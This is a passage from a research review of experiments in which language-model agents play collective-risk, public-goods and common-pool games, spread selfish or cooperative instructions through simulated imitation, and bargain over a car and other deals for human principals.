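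The groups also fared differently in ways the averages don't show. Grok 4.20's groups usually filled the pool by round seven, and then each player paid another 13 units on average. Qwen3-235B's players paid 2 units in almost every round and then nothing in the last, which typically left the pool at 108. They missed the target in 108 of 110 games, and would have reached it in every game if each player had repeated its ninth move in the last round. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20 both reached the target every time, but Gemini's players kept 20 units each and Grok's kept 5.

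### What changes when the prompt changes

The basic prompt mentions twice that an equal split means 2 units per round. When Huynh and colleagues deleted both hints, no model paid noticeably less. Gemini could still work out the split by dividing the 120-unit target by six players and ten rounds. Grok 4.20's players paid almost everything they had, and Qwen3-235B's average payment rose from 18 units to 35. Qwen's groups now always reached the target, but they overpaid so much that their average payoff fell by half.

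The basic prompt also calls the pool a "climate account" and the loss a "disaster". When the prompt used neutral wording and left out the word "must", the same four models still paid when there was no risk. Their payments changed much more when Huynh and colleagues also told each player to care only about its own final payoff. The next table shows average payments under the neutral wording, with and without that goal.

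| | No risk, no goal stated | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Claude and Gemini contributed at zero risk mostly when nobody had given them a goal. Once they had one, they stopped contributing at zero risk but still contributed a full share at 10%. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and a fair share at high risk. The 7.7 units it contributed at 10% risk had no benefit, because none of those groups reached the target.

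Huynh and colleagues tested only one version of the goal, a selfish one. Also prompting the agents to maximise the group's payoff would have shown whether they were responding to the selfish goal in particular or to any clear goal.

### Right answers and unchanged moves

One possible explanation is that the models can't do the arithmetic. To check, Huynh and colleagues repeated some of the games and asked one agent in each whether it would have more money on average by paying 2 units every round and reaching the target or by paying nothing and missing it.

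Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly every time, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 99% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84% of the time. These models nearly always answered that paying nothing was better at 10% risk, and mostly answered that paying was better at 90%. Yet the agents in those same seats paid almost the same amount on average, 20.1 units at 10% risk and 20.3 at 90%. Qwen3-235B always answered that paying nothing was better, even at 90% risk, but still paid 18 units.

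These answers do not establish that the agents knew the best move and ignored it. Each question went to the model in a separate call, so the agent had no memory of its answer when it next moved. The question also set out the two outcomes side by side, whereas the request for a move left the agent to make that comparison itself and told it to output only its decision. And a very cautious player could answer correctly and still prefer the safe 20 units. Still, a developer who only quizzed these models about the game would get a misleading picture of how they play it.

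### Partners that never change their minds

Huynh and colleagues also placed single agents among five scripted players, programs that each follow a fixed rule. If the five never pay, the group cannot reach the target, and if they always pay 4, they reach it without the agent. In both cases the agent does best by paying nothing, but no model did so in any of the 500 games.

That standard is harsh because an agent cannot know in round one what its partners will do. A fairer measure is how much the agent paid after the outcome could no longer change, which was usually after round six. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna paid almost nothing after that point. Qwen3-235B paid another 12 units on average when its partners never paid, and another 8 when they always paid 4. Grok 4.20 paid another 11 and 16 units in the same two cases. The prompt does not show the running total, so an agent might not notice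 that the pool is full. This is a weaker excuse for an agent that keeps paying after its five partners have paid nothing for six rounds.

For every model except Grok, the kind of partner explained most of the variation in how much the agent contributed, and the level of risk explained almost none. Claude and Gemini behaved roughly as if they followed a rule such as "contribute your share until the pool is full", responding to the other players but not to the risk. Grok 4.20 came closer to acting purely out of habit. It opened with 2 units in about half of its games and with 4 in the rest, before it could know anything about its partners, and then mostly repeated that move to the end.

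A habit that does little harm among copies of one model can make a mixed group fail. All-Gemini groups always reached the target, but when one Qwen3-235B agent replaced a Gemini agent, only 11 of 30 groups did. The others usually failed because Qwen didn't pay in the last round. If everyone has paid 2 units per round, the pool holds 108 units before the last round, and the group needs all six agents to pay again.

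By skipping that payment, Qwen keeps 22 units instead of 20, but the catastrophe may now destroy them. At 90% risk, 22 units are worth only 2.2 on average. If the others pay, skipping benefits Qwen only when 22(1 − p) is more than 20, where p is the risk, so p must be below about 9%. In the games at 10%, 50% and 90% risk, Qwen therefore lowered its own expected payoff and those of the five other players. It still finished slightly ahead of them, because it had 22 units at risk and they had 20. Ranking the agents by payoff within the group would put Qwen first, and Qwen did spread the most in a simulation where agents in a single group of six copied higher earners.

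Groups of five Claude Haiku 4.5 agents and one Qwen agent reached the target in all 30 games. The Claude agents tend to contribute about one unit more than their share. This looks slightly wasteful when they play only with each other, but in the mixed groups their five extra units more than cover the 2 units missing from Qwen's contribution.

### Does reasoning make models selfish?

A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. If agents cooperate out of habit, this reasoning might lead them to stop. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a pattern that seemed to fit this idea. Seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game with 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6. Before contributing, each agent chose between two groups. In one group, members could spend a token after contributing to give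 another member one token or take three away.

All four ordinary models contributed more than any of the reasoning models. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens per round, about as much as the 18.3 that people gave in an earlier experiment with a similar design, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. People used punishments more often than rewards, whereas every model did the opposite.

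However, the models differed in much more than whether they reasoned, because several companies had trained them in different ways. Within one model, o3-mini, contributions rose with more reasoning, from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the last figure comes from a single run. At the low and medium settings, o3-mini gave around half of its tokens in nearly every round, so a reasoning model can evidently have a fixed habit too.

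The agents' explanations suggest that they may also have differed in how well they understood the game. The prompt gave no goal, but o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Llama also wrote about its own payoff, but argued that larger contributions would raise it. In a group of seven, an agent gets back only 1.6/7, or 0.23 tokens, for each token it contributes. Llama's better argument was that generosity might earn it rewards from others, but some of its cooperation may have rested on a mistake about the direct return. Although o1-mini may have understood the game better, it earned 39.8 tokens per round against Llama's 46.8, because its partners reasoned the same way.

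Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, came closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. They had GPT-4o play a single round of a four-player public goods game, with and without instructions to reason in steps. The model contributed in 96% of trials without the instructions and in 33% when told to use 15 steps. Most of the drop came within the first five or six steps.

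This is good evidence that making GPT-4o deliberate can change its choice. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the final step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", so the extra steps could add a selfish goal as well as more thought.

Li and Shirado also compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies. In the public goods game, cooperation fell from 96% for GPT-4o to 20% for o1, and from 100% for the ordinary version of Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2% for the reasoning version. Extended thinking lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate only from 99% to 93%. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, cooperated in only 23% of trials.

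When GPT-4o and o1 played together for ten rounds, GPT-4o cooperated less and less while o1 cooperated more, so GPT-4o's initial generosity was not fixed. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall.

Results from newer models further weaken the case that reasoning makes models less cooperative. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The company that trained a model predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time, and its thinking version 26.5%.

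In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models respond to partners and payoffs. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which can all reason before answering, played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Some partners played generously, while others were extortionate, cooperating just enough to keep the other side cooperating. The models' choices depended mainly on the partner's strategy and the reputation the prompt gave the partner. In a different game, where cooperating always pays more, they cooperated almost every time, more reliably than older models without reasoning had.

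A model that always cooperated out of habit would do well in that second game, but its choices in the prisoner's dilemma would not depend on its partner, while a model that always defected would fail the second game. These three models did adapt, and reasoning probably helped. Reasoning seems to weaken some models' habitual generosity, but its effect depends on what the model takes its goal to be and how its partners behave.

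### Why some experiments find cooperation and others defection

If an experiment doesn't state a goal, the model has to infer one from the rest of the prompt, so the wording has a lot of influence. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) showed this by putting the prisoner's dilemma and a two-player public goods game into three business stories in which cooperating was also the ethical choice. In one, two partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In another, rival AI companies decide whether to train their models on data that violates users' privacy. The third is about making a household cleaner without harming the environment.

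All nine models cooperated more in these stories than in a neutral version of the games. GPT-4o's cooperation rate rose from 20% to 68%. In the stories, GPT-4o-mini cooperated most, at 76%, and a Qwen3-235B model that reasons before answering cooperated least, at 8%, up from zero. The models generally cooperated most in the contract story and least in the privacy story, even though violating privacy harms outsiders. Backmann and colleagues suggest this is because the players are partners in the contract story and competitors in the privacy story.

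Rephrasing some of the prompts without changing the story moved the two tested models' cooperation by less than two percentage points on average, so those models responded to the content rather than the exact phrasing. But phrasing can matter for other models. One of Huynh and colleagues' rewordings kept all the rules and both hints, yet it cut Grok 4.20's average payment from 35 units to 21.

Cooperation also depends on the available moves. In the collective-risk game, the target, the number of players and the number of rounds together imply a fair share of 2 units per round, which is easy to work out even without a hint. The prisoner's dilemma has no middle option. Every model that Backmann and colleagues tested cooperated less in it than in the public goods game, partly because, in GPT-4o's case, the model often made partial contributions when it could. The lack of a middle option may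 also be one reason why the Qwen3-235B model in their study looks so selfish, while the one in the collective-risk game contributed nearly half of its units. However, the two were different versions, and only one used reasoning.

Repetition can raise or lower cooperation. It gives a selfish agent a reason to cooperate, and recent models in *CoopEval* mostly defect when they play only once. But an agent that sees a longer record also sees more defections to react to. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Gemma-3-12B cooperated nearly 100% of the time in one dilemma, regardless of how many past rounds it could see. GPT-OSS-20B, playing without reasoning, cooperated 87% of the time when it saw no past rounds and 25% when it saw 80, although its results varied a lot between runs.

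The last round of a game of known length helps show whether agents cooperate out of habit or calculation, because the other player can no longer retaliate. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, so its earlier cooperation depended on there being more rounds to come. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20% for people. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but it may also just not have taken into account that it could defect without retaliation.

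When agents have reputations, a selfish goal doesn't determine whether they cooperate. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, told agents to finish with as many units as possible. In each round, one member of a random pair could give some of its units to the other, who received twice that amount. The giver could see how the receiver had recently treated someone else. After 12 rounds, the richer half of the group survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

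Over ten such generations, GPT-4o's groups became less generous in all five runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's became much more cooperative in three of five. In those three runs, first-generation agents had given away an average of at least 50% of their units, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Five runs are too few to establish a tipping point, but they show that groups using the same model and instructions can end up with very different levels of cooperation. Letting agents spend units to punish others helped Claude's groups but hurt those of Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose agents punished far more often.

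### When the principal's interests change

An agent's habit of cooperating can help the person it acts for. When the risk is high, the collective-risk game can end well or badly depending on what the players expect of each other, and an agent that reliably contributes its share makes the good outcome more likely. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's groups did as well as any group could when the risk was 50% or more.

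Suppose a firm has used this agent for years at 90% risk, and new flood defences then cut the risk to 10%. The agent still pays 20 units. If no firm paid anything, each would average 36, so the habit now costs the firm 16 units per game. The firm could not have predicted this from the agent's excellent record, because the whole record comes from a situation in which the habit happened to be right.

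Telling the agent to care only about the firm's payoff would not have fixed the problem, because Gemini still paid a full share at 10% risk when given that goal. A more specific instruction, such as the level of risk above which to pay, might work better, but Huynh and colleagues did not test one. If the firm's agent stopped paying while the other five continued, the firm would average 36 units. The others would each fall from 20 units to an average of 18, because they would have paid and still faced the risk.

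The habit can also change from one model version to the next, even when the principal's interests stay the same. In Affonso's data, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 57% for Gemini 3. A principal who switches to a newer model and keeps the same instructions may therefore get an agent that cooperates much more or much less often.

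## What happens when people choose the instructions and copy what pays?

In most shared-resource experiments, the experimenter writes every agent's instructions. In real use, people choose the model and the instructions, and that choice can itself be a social dilemma. In the public goods game, a user who tells an obedient agent to "look after me" earns more than one who tells it to look after the group, but everyone earns less when all users choose the first instruction than when all choose the second.

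If users notice who earns more and copy that person's instructions, selfish instructions could spread until everyone is worse off. Willis and colleagues simulated this process, often called a race to the bottom. One situation they have in mind is an online service that many AI assistants share, which slows down for everyone if too many of them use it heavily. The assistants act too quickly and too often for users to approve each request, so users can control only the general instruction.

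### From one word to a program

Willis and colleagues gave three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) the rules of a game and asked them to design strategies with a particular attitude. Four words described a collective attitude (altruistic, benevolent, collective and prosocial) and four described a selfish one (individualistic, opportunistic, self-interested and selfish). The models described each strategy in ordinary language, then turned the description into a short computer program. Across three games, they produced 128 strategies for each combination of word, model and game, for a total of 9,216 programs.

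From then on, only the programs played. This makes games with hundreds of players practical, and it lets a developer read a strategy before using it. But a program can respond only in ways its code provides for. The programs could not communicate, and they were told how many of the others had cooperated in the previous round but not which ones.

Each game lasts 20 rounds, and players choose between two moves, such as contributing everything or nothing in the public goods game. The collective-risk game is simpler than the one Huynh and colleagues used. In each round, every player receives 2 points if at least half of the group contributes, and anyone who doesn't contribute keeps 1 extra point. In the common-pool game, players take a small or a large share of a stock that regrows. If they all take the large share in the same round, nothing is left for the rest of the game.

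The same attitude led to different levels of cooperation depending on the model. Willis and colleagues tested every program against all possible sequences of opponents' moves in a short four-player game. In the public goods game, Claude's collective programs cooperated 68% of the time and its selfish programs 8%. Gemini's collective programs cooperated 39% of the time and its selfish programs 14%.

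In the common-pool game, a user who chose the word "collective" would also have got a more selfish agent than one who chose "benevolent". All three models wrote programs for "collective" that were more like their selfish programs than like those they wrote for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial".

### Copying better-paid users

To study imitation, Willis and colleagues let their 512 simulated users copy each other's choice of model and attitude. Each user's agent runs a program drawn at random from those the model wrote for that attitude. In every generation, the agents play four games each in random groups. Each user then meets another user at random and learns which model and attitude the other uses and roughly how well it has paid. User i copies user j with probability

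1 / (1 + exp(−β(π_j − π_i))),

where π_i and π_j are the two users' earnings on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets how much earnings matter. In the main experiment, β is 1. A user then copies an equally well-paid peer half of the time, and a peer who earned a tenth of the scale more 52% of the time. Even the largest possible gap raises the probability only to 73%. A small advantage can still add up, because the simulation runs for 2,000 generations. Now and then, a user also switches to a random model or attitude.

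The table shows averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare efficiency is the group's total payoff on a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%).

| | Welfare efficiency, groups of 4 | Welfare efficiency, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
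| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Large groups of simulated users scored 23% in the collective-risk game, about as badly as if they had all been free-riding. A group of 64 in which nobody ever contributes scores 24%, because it avoids the worst outcome, which is to fall one contributor short of the threshold and waste all the contributions.

The share of users with a selfish attitude is a poor predictor of how well a group does. When Willis and colleagues raised β to 4, so that earnings mattered more, the share of collective users in the common-pool game with groups of four fell from 56% to 12%, yet welfare efficiency rose from 91% to 94%. At that setting, 87% of users had Gemini with a selfish attitude, and its selfish programs manage the stock well in small groups. In groups of 64, even Gemini's collective programs reached only about 50% efficiency playing among themselves.

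### Why small groups protect cooperation

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection, in which cooperation spreads because cooperative groups do better than others. Suppose half of all users are collective. In a group of four, the chance that a collective user's three partners are all collective is one in eight, and such a group can earn a lot. In a group of 64, the chance that all 63 partners are collective is about one in nine quintillion.

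This cannot be the whole explanation, because a selfish user is just as likely to end up with three collective partners. The collective attitude earns more only if those partners respond to how the fourth player behaves.

In the four-player public goods game, Gemini's collective programs behave roughly as if they contribute only when all three other players contributed in the previous round. Four players who follow this rule strictly, and contribute in the first round, each earn 2 points per round, or 40 over the 20 rounds. If one player instead never contributes, that player earns 2.5 points in the first round and 1 point in each later round, after the others stop contributing, for a total of 21.5.

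Claude's and GPT's collective programs are more forgiving and closer to a rule of contributing if at least one other player did. A free-rider among three players who follow that rule earns 2.5 points every round, or 50 in total, so forgiveness rewards the selfish attitude.

In a group of 64, a single player hardly changes the number of contributors that the others see, so they have little reason to respond to it. A contributor also gets back only a thirty-second of its contribution in a group of 64, compared with half in a group of four. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the damage came from the number of players and how much from the lower return.

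Willis and colleagues repeated the simulation with 16 games per generation instead of four, which evens out users' luck with their partners. Welfare efficiency in groups of four barely changed, at 63%, 57% and 90%. This suggests that chance meetings between a few collective users were not the main reason cooperation survived.

### When the smallest contributor wins

Huynh and colleagues also studied imitation, using payoffs from games that the models played themselves. For every pair of their five models, they ran groups of six in every possible mix and recorded what each model earned. They then calculated which model would spread if users tended to copy peers who earned more. The calculation assumes that new models arrive so rarely that each one, starting with a single user, either takes over the population or dies out before the next arrives.

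They compared a population of six, which forms a single group, with a population of 30, which forms random groups of six. The percentage after each model's name is the long-run share of time during which the whole population uses that model.

| | 10% risk | 50% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leading model, population of 6** | Qwen3-235B (89%) | Qwen3-235B (66%) | Qwen3-235B (47%) |
| **Games that reach the target** | 9% | 28% | 47% |
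| **Leading model, population of 30** | Qwen3-235B (100%) | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (100%) | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (100%) |
| **Games that reach the target** | 0% | 100% | 100% |

If users instead picked one of the five models at random, about 75% of games would reach the target at each level of risk, so imitation in a single group does worse than random choice.

Qwen leads in a single group because it tends to skip the last payment, which leaves it slightly ahead of its partners. At 90% risk, one Qwen agent among five Gemini agents averages 9.5 units and the Gemini agents average 9.2, whereas six Gemini agents would have 20 each. A population of six has no separate all-Gemini group for comparison, so Qwen looks like the best choice because it reduces its partners' payoffs slightly more than its own.

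In a population of 30, the 24 Gemini users in the other groups still get 20 units each, so the 29 Gemini users average about 18 units, nearly twice as much as the Qwen user.

A slightly larger population is enough to reverse the result. With seven users, a Gemini user has a one-in-six chance of playing in a group without Qwen, which raises Gemini's average at 90% risk to 11 units, above Qwen's 9.5. At 50% risk, reversing the result takes eight users.

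At 10% risk, Qwen wins in both populations, although its users average only 19.5 units when they could average 36 by paying nothing. People can't find this option by copying others because all five models pay something at that level of risk.

The winner also depends on which models are available and how much weight users give to earnings. Without Gemini, GPT-5.6 Luna would take over the population of 30 at 50% and 90% risk. If users gave earnings much less weight, no model would clearly dominate the population of six.

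### Large groups and large populations

Larger groups seem to harm cooperation in one simulation, and a larger population seems to help it in the other. Willis and colleagues always had 512 users and changed how many of them shared a resource. Huynh and colleagues kept the group at six and changed how many users there were to copy. Cooperation did fairly well with groups of four in the first simulation and with a population of 30 in the second. These two setups are the most alike, because in both, users are spread over many small groups and compare themselves with people outside their own.

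The two simulations also differ in how much free-riding a group can have and still reach the target. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's groups contribute exactly enough to reach it, so one defector can easily make the group fall short. Defecting is therefore unprofitable when the risk is high.

Groups that contribute more than necessary are safer but easier to exploit. In Willis and colleagues' collective-risk game, only half of the players need to contribute, and the collective programs contribute much more often than this requires. A selfish user can keep the extra point without putting the group at risk of missing the threshold. This probably helps explain why only 18% of users remained collective even in groups of four.

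The same thing happens around Grok 4.20, which contributes almost everything it has. At 90% risk, one GPT-5.6 Luna agent among five Grok agents averaged 30.6 units, while the Grok agents averaged 5.8.

Finally, users had different choices in the two studies. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, they could ask for a selfish agent. Huynh and colleagues gave all five models the same prompt, which stated no goal, and even Qwen paid nearly its fair share. Their result shows which of the five models' behaviors would spread, but not whether users would abandon a fair-share model for one with selfish instructions.

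### What people choose for their delegates

Simulated users copy what pays because the researchers programmed them to. Experiments with real participants show what people do when a program plays for them. People have written prompts for bargaining agents, but the experiments most similar to these simulations did not use language models. Their delegates were much simpler programs that followed a few fixed rules, such as "pay 2 units every round" or "pay only if the others paid less than 10".

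*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) used the six-player game with 90% risk. When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. When each person chose one of five ready-made delegates, 13 of 15 groups reached it. When people set up their own delegates, 7 of 8 did. With so few groups, these differences could easily be due to chance.

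The 48 people who set up their own delegates were free to choose one that never contributed, but only 8% did. Another 31% chose one that always paid the fair share, and 41% chose one that stepped in when the others contributed too little. Most of the 48 still said they would rather play for themselves next time.

These people chose only once, before they could see what anyone had earned. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), 460 people played twice in groups of four, with a target of 80 units and a 50% risk. Some played for themselves and others programmed delegates. After the first game, everyone saw what each member of their group had earned, and people with delegates also saw each other's programs. They then learned that they would play once more with the same group,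 and those with delegates could reprogram them first.

This is a small test of the idea that people copy what pays. The member who contributes least always ends up with the most money, so people who copied the top earner would contribute less. After a failed first game, people with delegates instead contributed more. They contributed less after a success, which fits copying but also makes sense if the group had contributed more than it needed to.

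When people could contribute only 0, 2 or 4 units per round, the groups with delegates contributed an average of 91.8 units in the first game and 79.9, almost exactly the target, in the second. Groups that played for themselves tended to give up on the target in the second game if they had missed it in the first.

Groups can miss the target even when the average contribution is close to it. When Terrucha and colleagues also allowed payments of 1 and 3 units, only about half of the groups with delegates reached the target, compared with 91% of groups whose members played for themselves. A person can watch the pool and make up a shortfall, but a delegate can do so only if its owner planned for it. Many of these failures seem to come from mistakes in the instructions rather than attempts to free-ride.

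An earlier theoretical model had suggested that such mistakes might do less harm. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024), in *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma*, compared simulated people who made errors while setting up a delegate with others who made errors while playing. With groups of six and a 90% risk, programming a delegate led to more success than playing directly as long as the chance of an error was below about 16%, and choosing a ready-made delegate did so below about 45%. But the simulated people who played directly could only follow one of five simple rules and make random errors. The real people in the later experiment could change their plans during the game, which may be why they did so much better than the model would suggest. The experiment also used a different group size and risk.

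It is also hard to judge an owner's intentions from an agent's behaviour. Only 16 of the 284 people with delegates had programmed one that ignored what the others did, yet most delegates contributed similar amounts from round to round, as if they followed a fixed rule. A delegate that contributed little could therefore have been programmed to contribute generously with different partners.

### Is there a race to the bottom?

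The simulation by Willis and colleagues is good evidence that copying can make everyone worse off in large groups. In groups of 64, selfish attitudes dominated all three games, whether users gave little or a lot of attention to earnings. But the simulated users can see how well other people's agents do and care only about that. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that real users may also be loyal to a brand, find it costly to switch, or want things other than the highest payoff.

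A race to the bottom could happen even if users can't see each other's earnings. A user could try a selfish instruction for a week and see whether it earns more. In a public goods group of 64, a contributor loses 97% of each contribution, so the gain from stopping would be obvious. A company that runs thousands of agents could make the same comparison and then change the default for all its customers. But a short trial would mislead users about a resource like the fishing lake, where overuse raises earnings at first but lowers them by more later.

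The outcome also depends on whom users compare themselves with. If they look only at rivals who share the same resource, they may copy whoever harms the others most, as in the population of six. If they also see groups elsewhere that manage their resource well, cooperation is more likely.

Other simulations suggest that selfish strategies do not always take over. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma while their strategy prompts evolved over 100 generations. Cooperation persisted in English, French and Hindi, although its stability depended on the language and on which agents were connected to each other. Players in a repeated two-player game can respond directly to a partner who defects, which is much harder in an anonymous group of 64.

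In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues had agents harvest a shared resource and learn from higher-earning peers. The agents could also punish each other and vote on a group rule. Cooperation could develop under these conditions with several models, so seeing who earns more does not always lead to overuse. Huynh and colleagues mention a study by Celiktemel and colleagues in which prompts became uncooperative when individuals competed but stayed prosocial when whole groups competed.

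Strategies can also change over generations for reasons other than agents copying successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes found that groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents often became more generous over time and groups of GPT-4o agents less generous. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that the models might have moved in these directions even without selection, because new agents rewrote the strategies they inherited. Its own experiment includes a neutral version without selection to check for this. The problem is smaller in the simulation by Willis and colleagues, where agents draw their programs from a fixed collection and random changes favour neither attitude.

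Even where copying favours selfishness, the simulation doesn't show how fast selfishness would spread. If each generation lasted a week, 2,000 generations would take 38 years, and companies replace their models far more often than that. The users may have settled on their final mix much earlier, but Willis and colleagues say their analysis is not meant to predict the timing.

Shared resources can suffer even if selfish instructions don't gradually spread. Willis and colleagues mention small code-hosting websites that went offline because of crawlers, programs that download web pages. The crawlers were competing to collect training data for language models and accidentally sent more requests than the sites could handle. This could happen without any company copying a more successful rival, since each could gain from downloading quickly while most of the harm fell on the sites and their other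 visitors.

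## How well do agents bargain for the people who send them?

When two agents bargain for different people, one person can lose money to the other, or both can lose because the agents fail to agree. The best evidence comes from experiments in which real people wrote the agents' instructions or owned the goods.

### One car, many sets of instructions

In *Agentic Interactions*, the agents haggled over a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles on it. If they made no deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. Economists call these fallbacks outside options. Any price between $18,000 and $22,000 makes both sides better off, and their gains add up to $4,000. At $19,000, for example, the seller gains $1,000 and the buyer gains $3,000.

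Each participant wrote one prompt for buying and one for selling, and could test them in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. The agents then negotiated with other participants' agents. The experimenters averaged what a participant's buyer and seller had gained, divided it by 1,000 and paid the result as a bonus. Someone whose agents always split the difference would get $2. If every negotiation ends in a deal, the participants' average bonus is also $2, whatever the prices. Better bargaining raises one person's bonus only by lowering someone else's, but every failed negotiation lowers the average.

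In an ordinary market, someone who pays $21,000 for a car may be in a hurry or love the colour, so the price alone doesn't show that their agent did badly. In this experiment, the experimenters decided what the car was worth to each side and paid everyone by the same formula. If two people's agents run on the same model and one person's earn more over many negotiations, the reason must be the instructions, because luck evens out. Attitudes to risk could still matter, since a cautious person might tell the agent to settle early rather than risk getting nothing, but this effect is probably small with so little money at stake.

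Imas and colleagues found that the agents' results varied at least as much as those of people who negotiated the same sale themselves, even though a model did all the bargaining for the agents' side of the comparison. According to notes on a seminar about *Agentic Interactions*, people most often settled on an even split, while the agents' results were more scattered, with peaks at an even split and at zero. A gain of zero could mean that the agents made no deal, so neither person gained anything, or that one agent gave the other the entire $4,000.

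In the slides for *Agentic Interactions*, Imas attributes about 17% of the variation in results to participants' personal characteristics and 63% to the embeddings of their prompts. An embedding is a long list of numbers computed from a text, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. The two percentages probably overlap, because no agent knew who had written its prompt, so a participant's gender or personality could affect the result only through the prompt. The 63% may also overstate the effect of the wording, because so many numbers can fit chance differences between agents as well as real ones.

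Since all participants had the same goal, a lasting difference in earnings measures machine fluency, or skill in instructing an agent. This seems to be a different skill from negotiating in person. According to the notes on *Agentic Interactions*, gender predicted results both when people bargained and when their agents did, but in opposite directions. According to the same notes, the experimenters counted a prompt as bad if it only set strict limits, such as a minimum and maximum price. A seller agent with such a prompt could sell the car for $18,100 without breaking any instruction.

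An employer faces a similar problem, because no employment contract covers every situation. Employers usually address it by paying for results, so that the employee wants what they want. Pay doesn't motivate a language model. When the prompt doesn't cover a situation, what the model does depends on aims that it acquired in training and that its principal can't inspect. *Agentic Interactions* calls this danger "specification hazard."

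### When a tough agent costs its own principal money

An agent's average gain is what it earns per deal multiplied by the share of its negotiations that end in a deal. Suppose that one agent in the car market is tough. It gets 60% of the $4,000 whenever it makes a deal, but a quarter of its negotiations fail. Another agent is more accommodating, gets slightly less than half and always makes a deal. (These numbers are invented.)

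| | Own gain per deal | Negotiations that end in a deal | Own average gain | Other side's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tough agent | $2,400 | 75% | $1,800 | $1,200 | $3,000 |
| Accommodating agent | $1,900 | 100% | $1,900 | $2,100 | $4,000 |

The tough agent earns its principal $100 less on average and leaves the other side $900 worse off. This $1,000 loss comes entirely from failed negotiations, so anyone who looked only at the signed contracts would still choose the tough agent.

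The competition in *Advancing AI Negotiations* produced a similar pattern. Its 278 participants wrote prompts for agents that conducted more than 180,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job. The rental and job negotiations covered several issues at once, so the agents could increase the combined value of a deal by trading concessions. For example, a landlord who mainly wants a long lease and a tenant who mainly wants a low rent can both do well if the tenant accepts a longer lease and the landlord a lower rent.

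GPT-4.5 scored every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness and pushing one's own interests), and a prompt could score high on both. Over all negotiations, including the failed ones, warm agents earned more than cold ones and created more value together with the other side, because they reached deals more often. In the rental and job negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points, and warmth made no clear difference to the joint total. Dominant agents earned more per deal but reached deals less often.

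The lower earnings per deal don't necessarily mean that warm agents gave in more easily. Suppose a warm agent and a cold one each meet an easy opponent and a difficult one. Both get $2,400 from the easy opponent, but only the warm agent reaches a deal with the difficult one, for $1,400. The warm agent then averages $1,900 per deal and the cold one $2,400, although the warm agent did at least as well against each opponent.

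The competition also can't show that warmth itself caused the deals, because participants chose their own wording, and people who write warm prompts may write more careful ones too. The transcripts do fit the idea that warmth helped, since warm agents asked more questions and expressed more gratitude, and negotiations with more of both were more likely to succeed. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh reports a caveat from Curhan, one of the organisers, that warmth should matter less when one side has most of the power, because a negotiator with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however coldly the other side behaves.

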